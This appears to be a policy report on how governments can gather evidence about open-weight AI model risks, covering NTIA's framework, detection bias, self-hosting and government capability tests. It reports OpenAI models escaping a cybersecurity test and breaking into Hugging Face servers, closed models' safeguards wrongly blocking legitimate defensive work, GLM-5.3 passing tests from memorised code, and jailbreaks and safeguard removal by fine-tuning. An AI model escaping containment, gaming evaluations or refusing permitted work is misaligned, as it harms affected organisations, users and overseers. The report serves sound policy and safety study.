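# Sources of Evidence for Governments Monitoring the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models

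## What governments need to know about open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, that determine its output for an input such as a typed question. The developer sets these numbers by training the model, which means running it on a vast number of examples and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. The trained weights are saved in a file that contains what the model has learned, and anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run the model. Llama 4, from the American company Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight models.

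The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file, and people can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs, usually a chat website or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Every request passes through the company's machines, so the company can filter it, look for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, this is partly how Anthropic, the developer of the closed-weight Claude models, learned in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

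Open-weight is a looser term than open source. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, points out that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and that some attach restrictive licences. The distinction matters little to someone watching for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and a licence won't stop a person who already intends a crime.

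Once someone has a model's weights, they can run it on their own computers or on ones rented from a cloud company, which is called self-hosting. The model can also be run by an inference provider, a business that runs models for paying customers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) notes that the developer sees none of this use by default, although an inference provider does at least know which model it is running.

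Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. These measures, along with monitoring and account bans, are a model's safeguards. The filters are separate programs, so a self-hosting user can leave them off. Removing the refusals takes more work, but fine-tuning (further training on a small set of chosen examples) can do it at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch. The modified models are often labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Few people need the skill to make one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and republish the model for ordinary users to download, and that thousands of such models are already in circulation.

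No one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the closed-weight GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that stores and distributes model files. Hugging Face could delete its copy, which would deter casual users, but downloaded copies would still work and their owners could share them.

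### The NTIA report

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the clearest official statement of what a government would have to find out about open-weight models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked the department to report on models with widely available weights, and NTIA collected 332 public comments before writing the report. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to show that restriction would never be appropriate.

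NTIA proposed a standing programme instead of giving a verdict. The government would collect evidence about what models can do and what happens when people use them, then compare chosen indicators with thresholds. If an indicator crossed a threshold, the government would act on the models or take other measures, such as restricting a dangerous material or improving the filters that catch fraudulent email.

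NTIA named developers, AI platforms, independent auditors and other companies in the market as sources of evidence. It also listed the results of standardised tests and of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find out what harm a model will help with, and indicators from the economic and social systems around the models. Police files, criminal forums and bank records would have to fall under those indicators, because nothing else on the list covers them.

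NTIA acknowledged that the United States still lacked the means to monitor many of the risks or respond well to them. It asked for technical specialists, social scientists and lawyers, and warned that a badly run programme could use up a lot of public money without much reducing the risks.

The executive order also defined the report's subject as models with at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA conceded that the models people use to make child sexual abuse images and non-consensual intimate images have well under 10 billion. A monitoring programme with that cut-off would miss this harm, which was already happening.

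### Timing and the policymaking runway

Most research on capabilities examines models that have already been released. NTIA worried that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release, when restricting it can do little. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench a useless measure, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

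NTIA proposed watching the leading closed-weight models as an early warning, since open-weight models tend to match their capabilities months or years later. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". Suppose it becomes clear in January that a closed model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and an open-weight model matches it in October. The government then has nine months to test the closed model, learn what its developer sees on its own service, and decide what to do. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the general gap at less than a year.

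A single figure for the runway can mislead, though, because the gap in average benchmark scores may differ from the gap in virology or hacking. CBS News reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, claims its open-weight Kimi K3 beats two leading closed models at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If that is true, there is no runway left for that skill. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning. On that view, the runway ends when somebody could make a modified model with the dangerous capability, which may be well before any developer publishes a model that already has it.

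### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open-weight model is the risk that its release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. A model that can help with a harmful task adds little risk there if a search engine helps just as well. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

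NTIA's version sets three conditions. The risk must be greater than the risk from comparable closed-weight models. It must also be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from non-AI technologies such as search engines. Finally, it must come from future open releases and add to the risk from open models that people have already downloaded, because no policy can withdraw those. Each condition requires a different comparison, so testing one new model in isolation cannot show that any of them is met. NTIA acknowledged that risks meeting all three were difficult to assess with the evidence available in 2024.

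Kapoor and colleagues broke the analysis into six steps: identify the threat and who poses it, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added, or marginal, risk, assess how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and they knew of no case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model. That judgement dates from February 2024 and should not be applied to the far more capable models of 2026. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake intimate images. Photo-editing software had long made such fakes possible, but an open image model fine-tuned on a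 particular person makes them easy for a non-expert and runs on a laptop or phone. There were also already real victims.

The weakness of the method is that its baseline moves, because each release joins the "existing open models" against which the next one is judged. For example, if ten successive releases each raise some risk by 5 per cent, each can pass as a small addition, but together they raise the risk by 63 per cent. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning in general terms. A government therefore needs to track the total level of harm over time as well as compare each release with existing models, and these two tasks require different data.

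### The monitoring template

NTIA's appendix shows how the programme might work for the risk that AI models let more people, in smaller teams, make a weapon. This would make a malicious person inside the country more likely to build and use one. The example has two indicators: the level of training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and where that person can get the materials. A grid then lists the responses the responsible agency would consider.

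| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
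| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

In NTIA's grid, "models" means restricting open weights, and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with, for example, biological or chemical data. NTIA used the grid to illustrate how a decision might be made and left the actual thresholds to subject experts.

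Each cell combines a claim about people with a claim about supplies, and the two claims require largely different data. To choose a column, evaluators need to know the model's uplift, which is the difference between how far a person with a given education gets with the model and how far a similar person gets without it. NTIA suggested starting with red-teaming of the best open and closed models, with experts judging how much help the model gave. That is a reasonable start, but experts can only guess what a hobbyist could manage, and a firmer answer requires trials with hobbyists. The doctoral column is harder to fill than it looks, because some people with doctorates could do the work without a model. Trials with them would have to measure the time saved or the colleagues no longer needed.

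Evaluators choosing a row need a list of materials and equipment, the law on each item, and some idea of how well sellers follow it. The available data varies a good deal by row. Heavily regulated items generate records of licences and refusals, while lightly regulated ones may generate purchase records, which also help to identify suspicious buyers. Specialist suppliers with no legal duties keep whatever records suit their business. Items sold in local shops may leave no useful record, so in the top row, where materials are easiest to get, a government would depend almost wholly on tests of the model.

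The boundaries between cells matter more than the cells themselves because crossing one can change the agency's response. In the row for light regulation, the agency does nothing if making the weapon still takes a doctorate, but considers restricting models or materials if a master's degree is enough. A trial with a handful of participants can't reliably distinguish between the two. The indicators also aren't independent. NTIA wanted evaluators to check whether a model finds ways to use more easily available materials, and a model that does so moves the weapon up the grid. The grid also has no baseline, so the agency would have to establish separately whether a search engine or an older open-weight model already lets someone with the same education make the weapon. If so, restricting the new model achieves little.

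### Capability, use and harm

The template covers what a model makes possible, which is one of three questions that governments tend to conflate. Nothing in it would show whether anyone is trying to make the weapon.

Governments need to know what a model can do, and they can find out through testing. Open weights make some tests easier, because any competent laboratory can download the model, remove its safeguards and measure what it can do without them. However, testers can't anticipate every use that people will find for a model.

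**Who is using it for harm?** Answering this requires evidence about people, such as service logs, seized computers, forum posts, and files left behind in a break-in. Even with this evidence, the link to a particular model is often weak. In NTIA's example, Llama 2, an earlier open-weight model from Meta, "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login credentials.

Governments need to know what harm results from a model's use. The evidence is victims, losses and damage, along with some estimate of what would have happened without the model. Harm depends as much on a society's defences as on the model's capability. Tse and colleagues therefore assess society's resilience separately, so the same model can be tolerable in a country where DNA suppliers screen their orders but not in one where they don't.

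A model's capabilities can be very different from the harm it has caused. A small image model of no concern to weapons experts has been used to harm people, while a model with alarming scores on biology tests may not have been used to harm anyone. A high test score is therefore poor evidence of misuse, and a count of victims is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

Governments can draw on these kinds of source:

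1. Capability tests by government bodies, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), including tests before a developer publishes the weights
2. Independent evaluators and controlled experiments with human participants
3. Threat reports, in which developers describe malicious use of their own services
4. Traces of models in malware and computer intrusions
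5. Hosting platforms' records and scans for exposed servers
6. Cybercrime forums and the trade in uncensored models
7. Intelligence agencies, police and hotlines for abuse images
8. AI incident databases and mandatory incident reports
9. Records that suppliers, cloud companies and banks keep

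## Why misuse of self-hosted models is hard to observe

Whether anyone has a record of a harmful request depends mostly on whose computer ran the model. Suppose a fraudster wants an email that seems to come from a company's payroll department and sends staff to a fake login page. Even a fairly small model can write it. The fraudster could send the same few lines of text to a developer's own service, to an inference provider, or to an open-weight model they run themselves on a rented cloud server or their own machine.

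### One request, four routes

| Where the model runs | Who can read the prompt | Who has the account and payment details | Who sees the user's network address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer and its payment processor | The developer |
| Inference provider | The provider | The provider and its payment processor | The provider |
| Rented cloud server | Normally only the user | The cloud company and its payment processor | The cloud company |
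| User's own machine | Only the user | Nobody | Nobody |

When someone uses a model through the developer's own service, the developer receives each request along with an account name, a time, a network address and often payment card details. A fraudster can falsify much of this by using a throwaway email address, a stolen card and a VPN, which hides the network address by relaying traffic through another computer. But the developer still has the text of the request and can compare it with the account's other requests.

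An inference provider can collect all the same details, but the model's developer gets none of them unless the provider passes them on. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, reviewed 87 papers, and found that the arrangements for sharing such information were immature. For example, it asks how a company that runs a model and is watching criminal groups who might use it should share what it knows. If the fraudster uses a chat app built on the provider's service, the provider itself may see only the app company's account.

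The fraudster downloads the weights onto a rented server, starts the model and connects to it over an encrypted link. The cloud company knows who rented a machine with a powerful graphics chip, which card paid for it, when it ran and which IP addresses connected to it. The bill for nine hours of payroll fraud looks much the same as the bill for nine hours of a student's coursework. The company doesn't normally look inside customers' machines, so a record of the prompt exists only if the fraudster's own software saves one.

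When a fraudster runs a model on their own machine, their prompts stay on that machine. A hosting platform may have recorded the download, but not what the person did next. The only copy of the prompts is in whatever chat history the software saved to disk.

Hardware limits this last route. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Anyone else who wants to use the strongest open model has to rent computing power or pay a provider, which usually requires an account. Misuse is therefore hardest to see when a small model is good enough, for example to write a fraudulent payroll email or make a fake intimate image.

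How long records are kept varies by company, contract and country. A developer may delete ordinary conversations on a schedule but keep those its filters flagged, and some business customers negotiate contracts that prevent the company from storing any prompts. Cloud companies generally keep billing records, which can remain after the customer cancels the server and its disk is deleted, as usually happens. If a victim reports the payroll email a year later, investigators may find the billing records but be unable to recover the prompt.

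A government with legal authority over a company can demand only the records the company kept, and this takes longer when the company is abroad. When a model runs on a private machine, no company holds records of its use, so police have to seize the machine, which means they must already suspect its owner. The email, the login page or the stolen money may lead them to a suspect, and these leave the same traces whether the fraudster used a hosted model or a self-hosted one.

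### What disappears with self-hosting

A request for one fake payroll email is weak evidence of fraud, since companies' own security staff write such emails to train employees. On a developer's service, the account's other requests can reveal the fraud, for example if the user asks for the same email for forty companies, a copy of a login page, and then advice on getting past spam filters. If ten new accounts share a payment card and send nearly identical requests, the developer can also treat them as one operation. With self-hosting, no company has these requests together, so nobody can compare them.

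Developers also cannot ban self-hosting users, who have no account to close. CBS News reported that when Anthropic found the biological misuse of Claude, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Banned users can open new accounts, but each return gives the developer another chance to recognise them. When someone misuses a self-hosted model, the developer gets no such chance and learns nothing from the misuse that might help it train a safer successor.

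Bengio and colleagues write that there are "fundamental limitations" to how thoroughly anyone can monitor open-weight models. They add that the same capability can be used in medicine or in a crime, so it can be difficult to tell legitimate from malicious use once the weights are public.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers infer patterns of misuse from abuse of comparable closed models, watch the modified models that people post publicly, and share warnings with other companies. They concede that these measures only partly substitute for observing misuse directly. Abuse of a closed model can indicate what kinds of crime to expect from users of an open one, but it is little help in estimating how many crimes they commit.

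Watermarks have a similar weakness. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output, such as a slight bias in word choice, that software can later detect. A company can add one to everything its closed model writes, but a self-hosting user can skip that step, and can often use fine-tuning to remove a watermark built into the weights. Even a watermark that survived would help only after somebody had found the email, because it wouldn't alert anyone to the request.

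### How the gap distorts the count

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose people commit 1,000 acts of misuse in a year, half with open-weight models and half with closed ones. If the chance that a source notices an act and ties it to a model is 1 per cent for open models and 20 per cent for closed ones, reports will cover about 5 open-model acts and 100 closed-model acts. Anyone who took the reports at face value would conclude that open models account for 4.8 per cent of misuse, when they really account for half.

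In general, if a share q of misuse uses open models, and the detection probabilities are d_o for open models and d_c for closed ones, then:

open share of reported cases = q·d_o / (q·d_o + (1 − q)·d_c)

A government has the opposite problem, because it sees the reported share and wants to know q. If s is the reported share and r is the ratio d_c/d_o, the formula rearranges to q = r·s / (1 − s + r·s). The government doesn't need to know either probability, only how many times larger one is than the other. Unfortunately, the answer is very sensitive to that ratio. With s fixed at 4.8 per cent:

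| d_c/d_o | True open share of misuse (q) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 5 | about 20% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | about 83% |

The same published figure is compatible with open-weight models being a minor part of the problem or most of it.

Trends in reported misuse can also mislead. If developers of closed models double their detection rate to 40 per cent, the open share of reports falls from 4.8 to 2.4 per cent even though nobody has changed their behaviour. If the original detection rates hold but stricter bans push 300 of the 500 closed-model acts to open models, reports cover about 8 open cases and 40 closed ones. The total drops from 105 to 48, which could be mistaken for success although the amount of misuse is unchanged.

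The detection probability for open models, d_o, can be low even when the crime is easy to notice. Many people who fall for a fraudulent payroll email will complain. If victims or police notice 20 per cent of these frauds, but investigators can link only one in twenty of those to an open-weight model, d_o is 1 per cent. Better forensic work could raise d_o without giving anyone access to the prompts.

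### What zero reports prove

A government may have no reports of some harms. If each act has the same chance d_o of being detected, independently of the others, the chance that all n acts go undetected is (1 − d_o)^n. If d_o were 1 per cent, to take an illustrative figure, 298 acts would still produce no reports about 5 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a government with no reports could therefore rule out 299 or more acts, but not 298 or fewer. If d_o were 20 per cent, it could rule out 14 or more.

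The figure of 298 is an upper limit, not an estimate, since a government would also see zero reports if there had been no cases. The limit is too low if a few groups are responsible for most cases. A group careful enough to hide one case can probably hide the next, so it may be safer to treat 298 as the upper limit on undetected groups instead of cases.

How easily misuse can be observed also depends on its severity. Everyone would notice a biological attack that killed thousands of people, whichever model had helped, so a lack of reports is good evidence that no such attack has happened. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has tried and failed, or is preparing an attack now.

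### Whether criminals prefer closed models

Most documented misuse involves closed models, and this may be because criminals use open models less. The best closed models have generally been more capable than the best open ones, and people can use them in a browser without installing anything or buying a graphics chip. Many fraudsters may also not think about the provider's logs, or may trust a false name to protect them.

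Developers' threat reports can't establish whether open or closed models are misused more, because each developer mainly sees its own service. Evidence that starts from the harm is more useful. For example, investigators can find AI-generated child sexual abuse material without a developer's logs. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making this material.

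That finding doesn't apply equally to other crimes. Closed image services try hard to block abuse material, which gives offenders an unusually strong reason to use open models. But a closed model may well write a payroll email for someone who claims to be testing staff. Criminals' preferences probably differ considerably by crime, so a single q for all misuse would hide differences that matter to governments. Any preference for closed models could also weaken as open models catch up.

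### Legitimate use is hidden too

Self-hosting conceals useful work for the same reasons that it conceals crime. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes the law firm's use of open-weight models where data can't leave the building, as with legally privileged material. It adds that closed services regularly refuse authorised security work, such as reproducing an attack on a system that the tester has permission to assess. Even if logs of that security work were available, they would look much like logs of someone preparing a crime.

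The clearest example of defensive use comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. CBS News reported that Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. This use became public because the break-in did. A bank that used an open model to fix a flaw before anyone exploited it would have little reason to announce it.

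A government that weighs known crimes against known benefits is therefore comparing two undercounts, and it doesn't know which one misses more. More monitoring would improve both counts, but many people self-host so that nobody else can read what they type. NIST lists the risk of infringing privacy and security among the barriers to monitoring, and one workshop participant asked how anyone could monitor a system with no outside connection.

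### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Companies argued publicly about these trade-offs in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. On 24 July, more than 70 companies and other organisations issued an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reported an early count of 77 signatories. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later signatories.

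The signatories conceded that modified versions of open-weight models are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that open weights let many more people find flaws and develop safeguards. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

Open weights can help outside testers find a model's flaws, but examining a model doesn't show how people have used it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also credits open weights with increasing transparency and allowing widespread red-teaming. Bengio and colleagues agree that a larger pool of testers makes finding a harmful flaw more likely, though not guaranteed. But laboratories could examine the model that wrote the payroll email without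 learning that anyone had asked for that email.

The Hugging Face break-in partly supports the signatories' complaint about closed models, because it suggests that a closed-model company can fail to notice what its own models are doing. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem, by which time Hugging Face had already detected and contained the intrusion. But OpenAI was eventually able to say whose models were responsible. If the intruder had been running an open-weight model on private hardware, there might have been no company that could do that.

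Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he thought open models potentially carried a higher risk of cyber and biological misuse, because it is "very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage" and nobody can withdraw them. He argued that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

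Amodei rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years at best. He wanted governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, and to use the results to judge whether open models pose a greater risk.

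Many of the signatories build, host or sell hardware for open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so commercial interest may influence both positions. That makes their agreement that open models are hard to track more persuasive. They disagree about what evidence should come before restrictions. The tests that Amodei wants don't depend on detecting misuse. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which governments are least likely to see when the models are open. With the illustrative probabilities above, a government that waits for ten demonstrated cases would act after about 50 instances of misuse with closed models, and after about 1,000 with open ones.

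## Capability tests by government bodies

CAISI and UK AISI have both published capability tests of open-weight models. These tests don't depend on anyone noticing misuse. Most of the models tested were Chinese, partly because Chinese developers have released the most capable open-weight models and partly because the Trump administration instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

### How a test works

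CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the test questions. The results also apply to the model as anyone can download it, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its own service. CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, to check for set-up mistakes that can make a model look weaker than it is, and got matching results.

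Evaluators then choose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Outsiders can check results on a public benchmark, but the model's training data may have included the answers. A private benchmark avoids that problem, but outsiders can't check the results. CAISI uses both kinds. Its CTF-Archive benchmark has 285 hacking puzzles from a public training site. In PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, the model has to rewrite programs in a different programming language.

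Memorisation can inflate test scores considerably. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how Irregular, a security company, planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Cutting the model off from the internet would not have prevented this, because the code was already in the weights.

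For hacking and programming tasks, evaluators run the model as an agent. Software passes the model's commands to a computer, sends back the results, and repeats this until the model finishes or runs out of budget. The budget is usually a number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent rereads its growing history at every step, so CAISI discounts the tokens it reads. CAISI counts every token the agent writes, 23 per cent of the distinct tokens it reads, and 2 per cent of all the tokens it reads, including repeats. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which 500,000 were distinct, would use 715,000 of the 1 million tokens that CAISI allows for a CTF-Archive puzzle.

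These choices affect the score. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

### Combining the scores

Models rarely take exactly the same tests, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. CAISI combines them using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

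p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. A model that solves half of a hard set of tasks therefore gets a higher ability than one that solves half of an easy set.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 and an 80 per cent chance means odds of 4. CAISI stretches the ability scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. For two models with scores A and B attempting the same task:

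odds for A / odds for B = 10^((A − B)/400)

A model 400 points stronger than another should have ten times the odds of solving a task, but how much its chance of success rises depends on the weaker model's chance. If the weaker model solves the task 10 per cent of the time, the stronger one should solve it about 53 per cent of the time. A 50 per cent chance would rise to about 91 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance to about 99 per cent.

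CAISI expresses a gap in months by finding when the best American models had the same score as the model being tested. The result depends on how fast the American models were improving. A gap of 200 points is eight months if they were gaining 25 points a month, but four months if they were gaining 50.

The method's single score also doesn't fully describe a model's ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Anthropic's closed-weight Claude Opus 4.6 on a mathematics benchmark, by 97 per cent to 92, but solved only 32 per cent of the CTF-Archive hacking puzzles, against 46 per cent for Opus. CAISI weighted five subjects equally in V4 Pro's overall score, so hacking counted for a fifth of it. A separate cyber score, which CAISI later calculated for GLM-5.2, would be more useful to a government worried about cybercrime.

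### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1.

CAISI also tested DeepSeek's safeguards with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used the jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. R1-0528 was also 12 times as likely as the leading American models to obey malicious instructions designed to divert it from a user's task, such as instructions to send phishing emails. This second finding concerns attacks on the model's users, so it provides little evidence about how criminals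 might use the model themselves.

CAISI's cost comparison was weaker. It reported that an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out that this compared the very large V3.1 with just one relatively small American model, GPT-5-mini. CAISI reasonably chose GPT-5-mini because the two performed similarly, but one pair of models can't establish that DeepSeek's models are generally expensive.

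Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and called it only a modest improvement on V3.1. The scores on two hacking benchmarks, in per cent, show why one benchmark is a poor guide:

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench (known software flaws) | Cybench (hacking puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
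| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 26.7 | 16.7 |

K2 Thinking scored highest among the open models on CVE-Bench, but on Cybench it scored below OpenAI's gpt-oss, which beat the closed-weight Claude Opus 4. The models' scores differed much less on general knowledge tests. On MMLU-Pro, for example, GPT-5 scored 89.8 per cent and K2 Thinking 89.3.

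In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 800 points, while GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

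DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models only about two months old. CAISI attributed much of the difference between those results and its own to the choice of benchmarks. It had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and included two that developers were unlikely to have trained on. V4 Pro did worse than Opus 4.6 on both. CAISI's figures also have a weakness, because it ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles and estimated the full score from those.

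CAISI again compared costs with only one small American model, GPT-5.4 mini, but this time the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. A criminal also pays for failed attempts, so this comparison could make an unreliable model look cheaper than it would be in practice.

By July, CAISI's estimate of the gap had shrunk. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Someone who leaves out the criminal purpose may therefore not need a jailbreak. CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easy misuse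 is, since users who host the model themselves can remove the refusals. It did not test any copies with the refusals removed.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI tested it together before the weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

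One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. Because the patch reveals the flaw, the model only has to turn it into an attack. A criminal might do the same with a security update to target people who haven't installed it. The benchmark gives partial credit for 16 stages of progress, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

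Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, so its 32 per cent score isn't the share of flaws for which it built working attacks. The leading American models achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 tasks on average. If the tasks were equally difficult and independent, zero successes in 41 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

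Small differences between benchmark scores deserve some caution. Two weeks before the joint test, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9. The model can't have improved between the tests, so its higher score of 24 per cent in the joint test probably comes from a difference in how the evaluators ran the benchmark. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is only about three times as large as that increase.

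The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The evaluators gave the model access to the network and up to 100 million tokens. They estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. TechInformed describes the test's 32 steps as checkpoints in a largely sequential attack, which starts with reconnaissance and breaking into a web application. The attacker then steals passwords, moves between machines, compromises the system that builds the company's software, and copies out data.

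Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. One of Kimi K3's attempts reached the end, which raised its average, and the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. Step 17 is about halfway by count but less than halfway through the work, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

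UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The model finished the cyber range in one of ten attempts, too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The best closed-weight models had finished the range in six or seven of ten attempts.

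The evaluators had switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full capabilities. The public can't normally use those unfiltered versions. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. The comparison can therefore help a government judge which model is more capable, but it understates how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal relative to the closed models the criminal can buy.

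### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate came from the network simulations and from 70 shorter hacking tasks, on which each model got five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. Only eight of the 70 tasks were expert-level.

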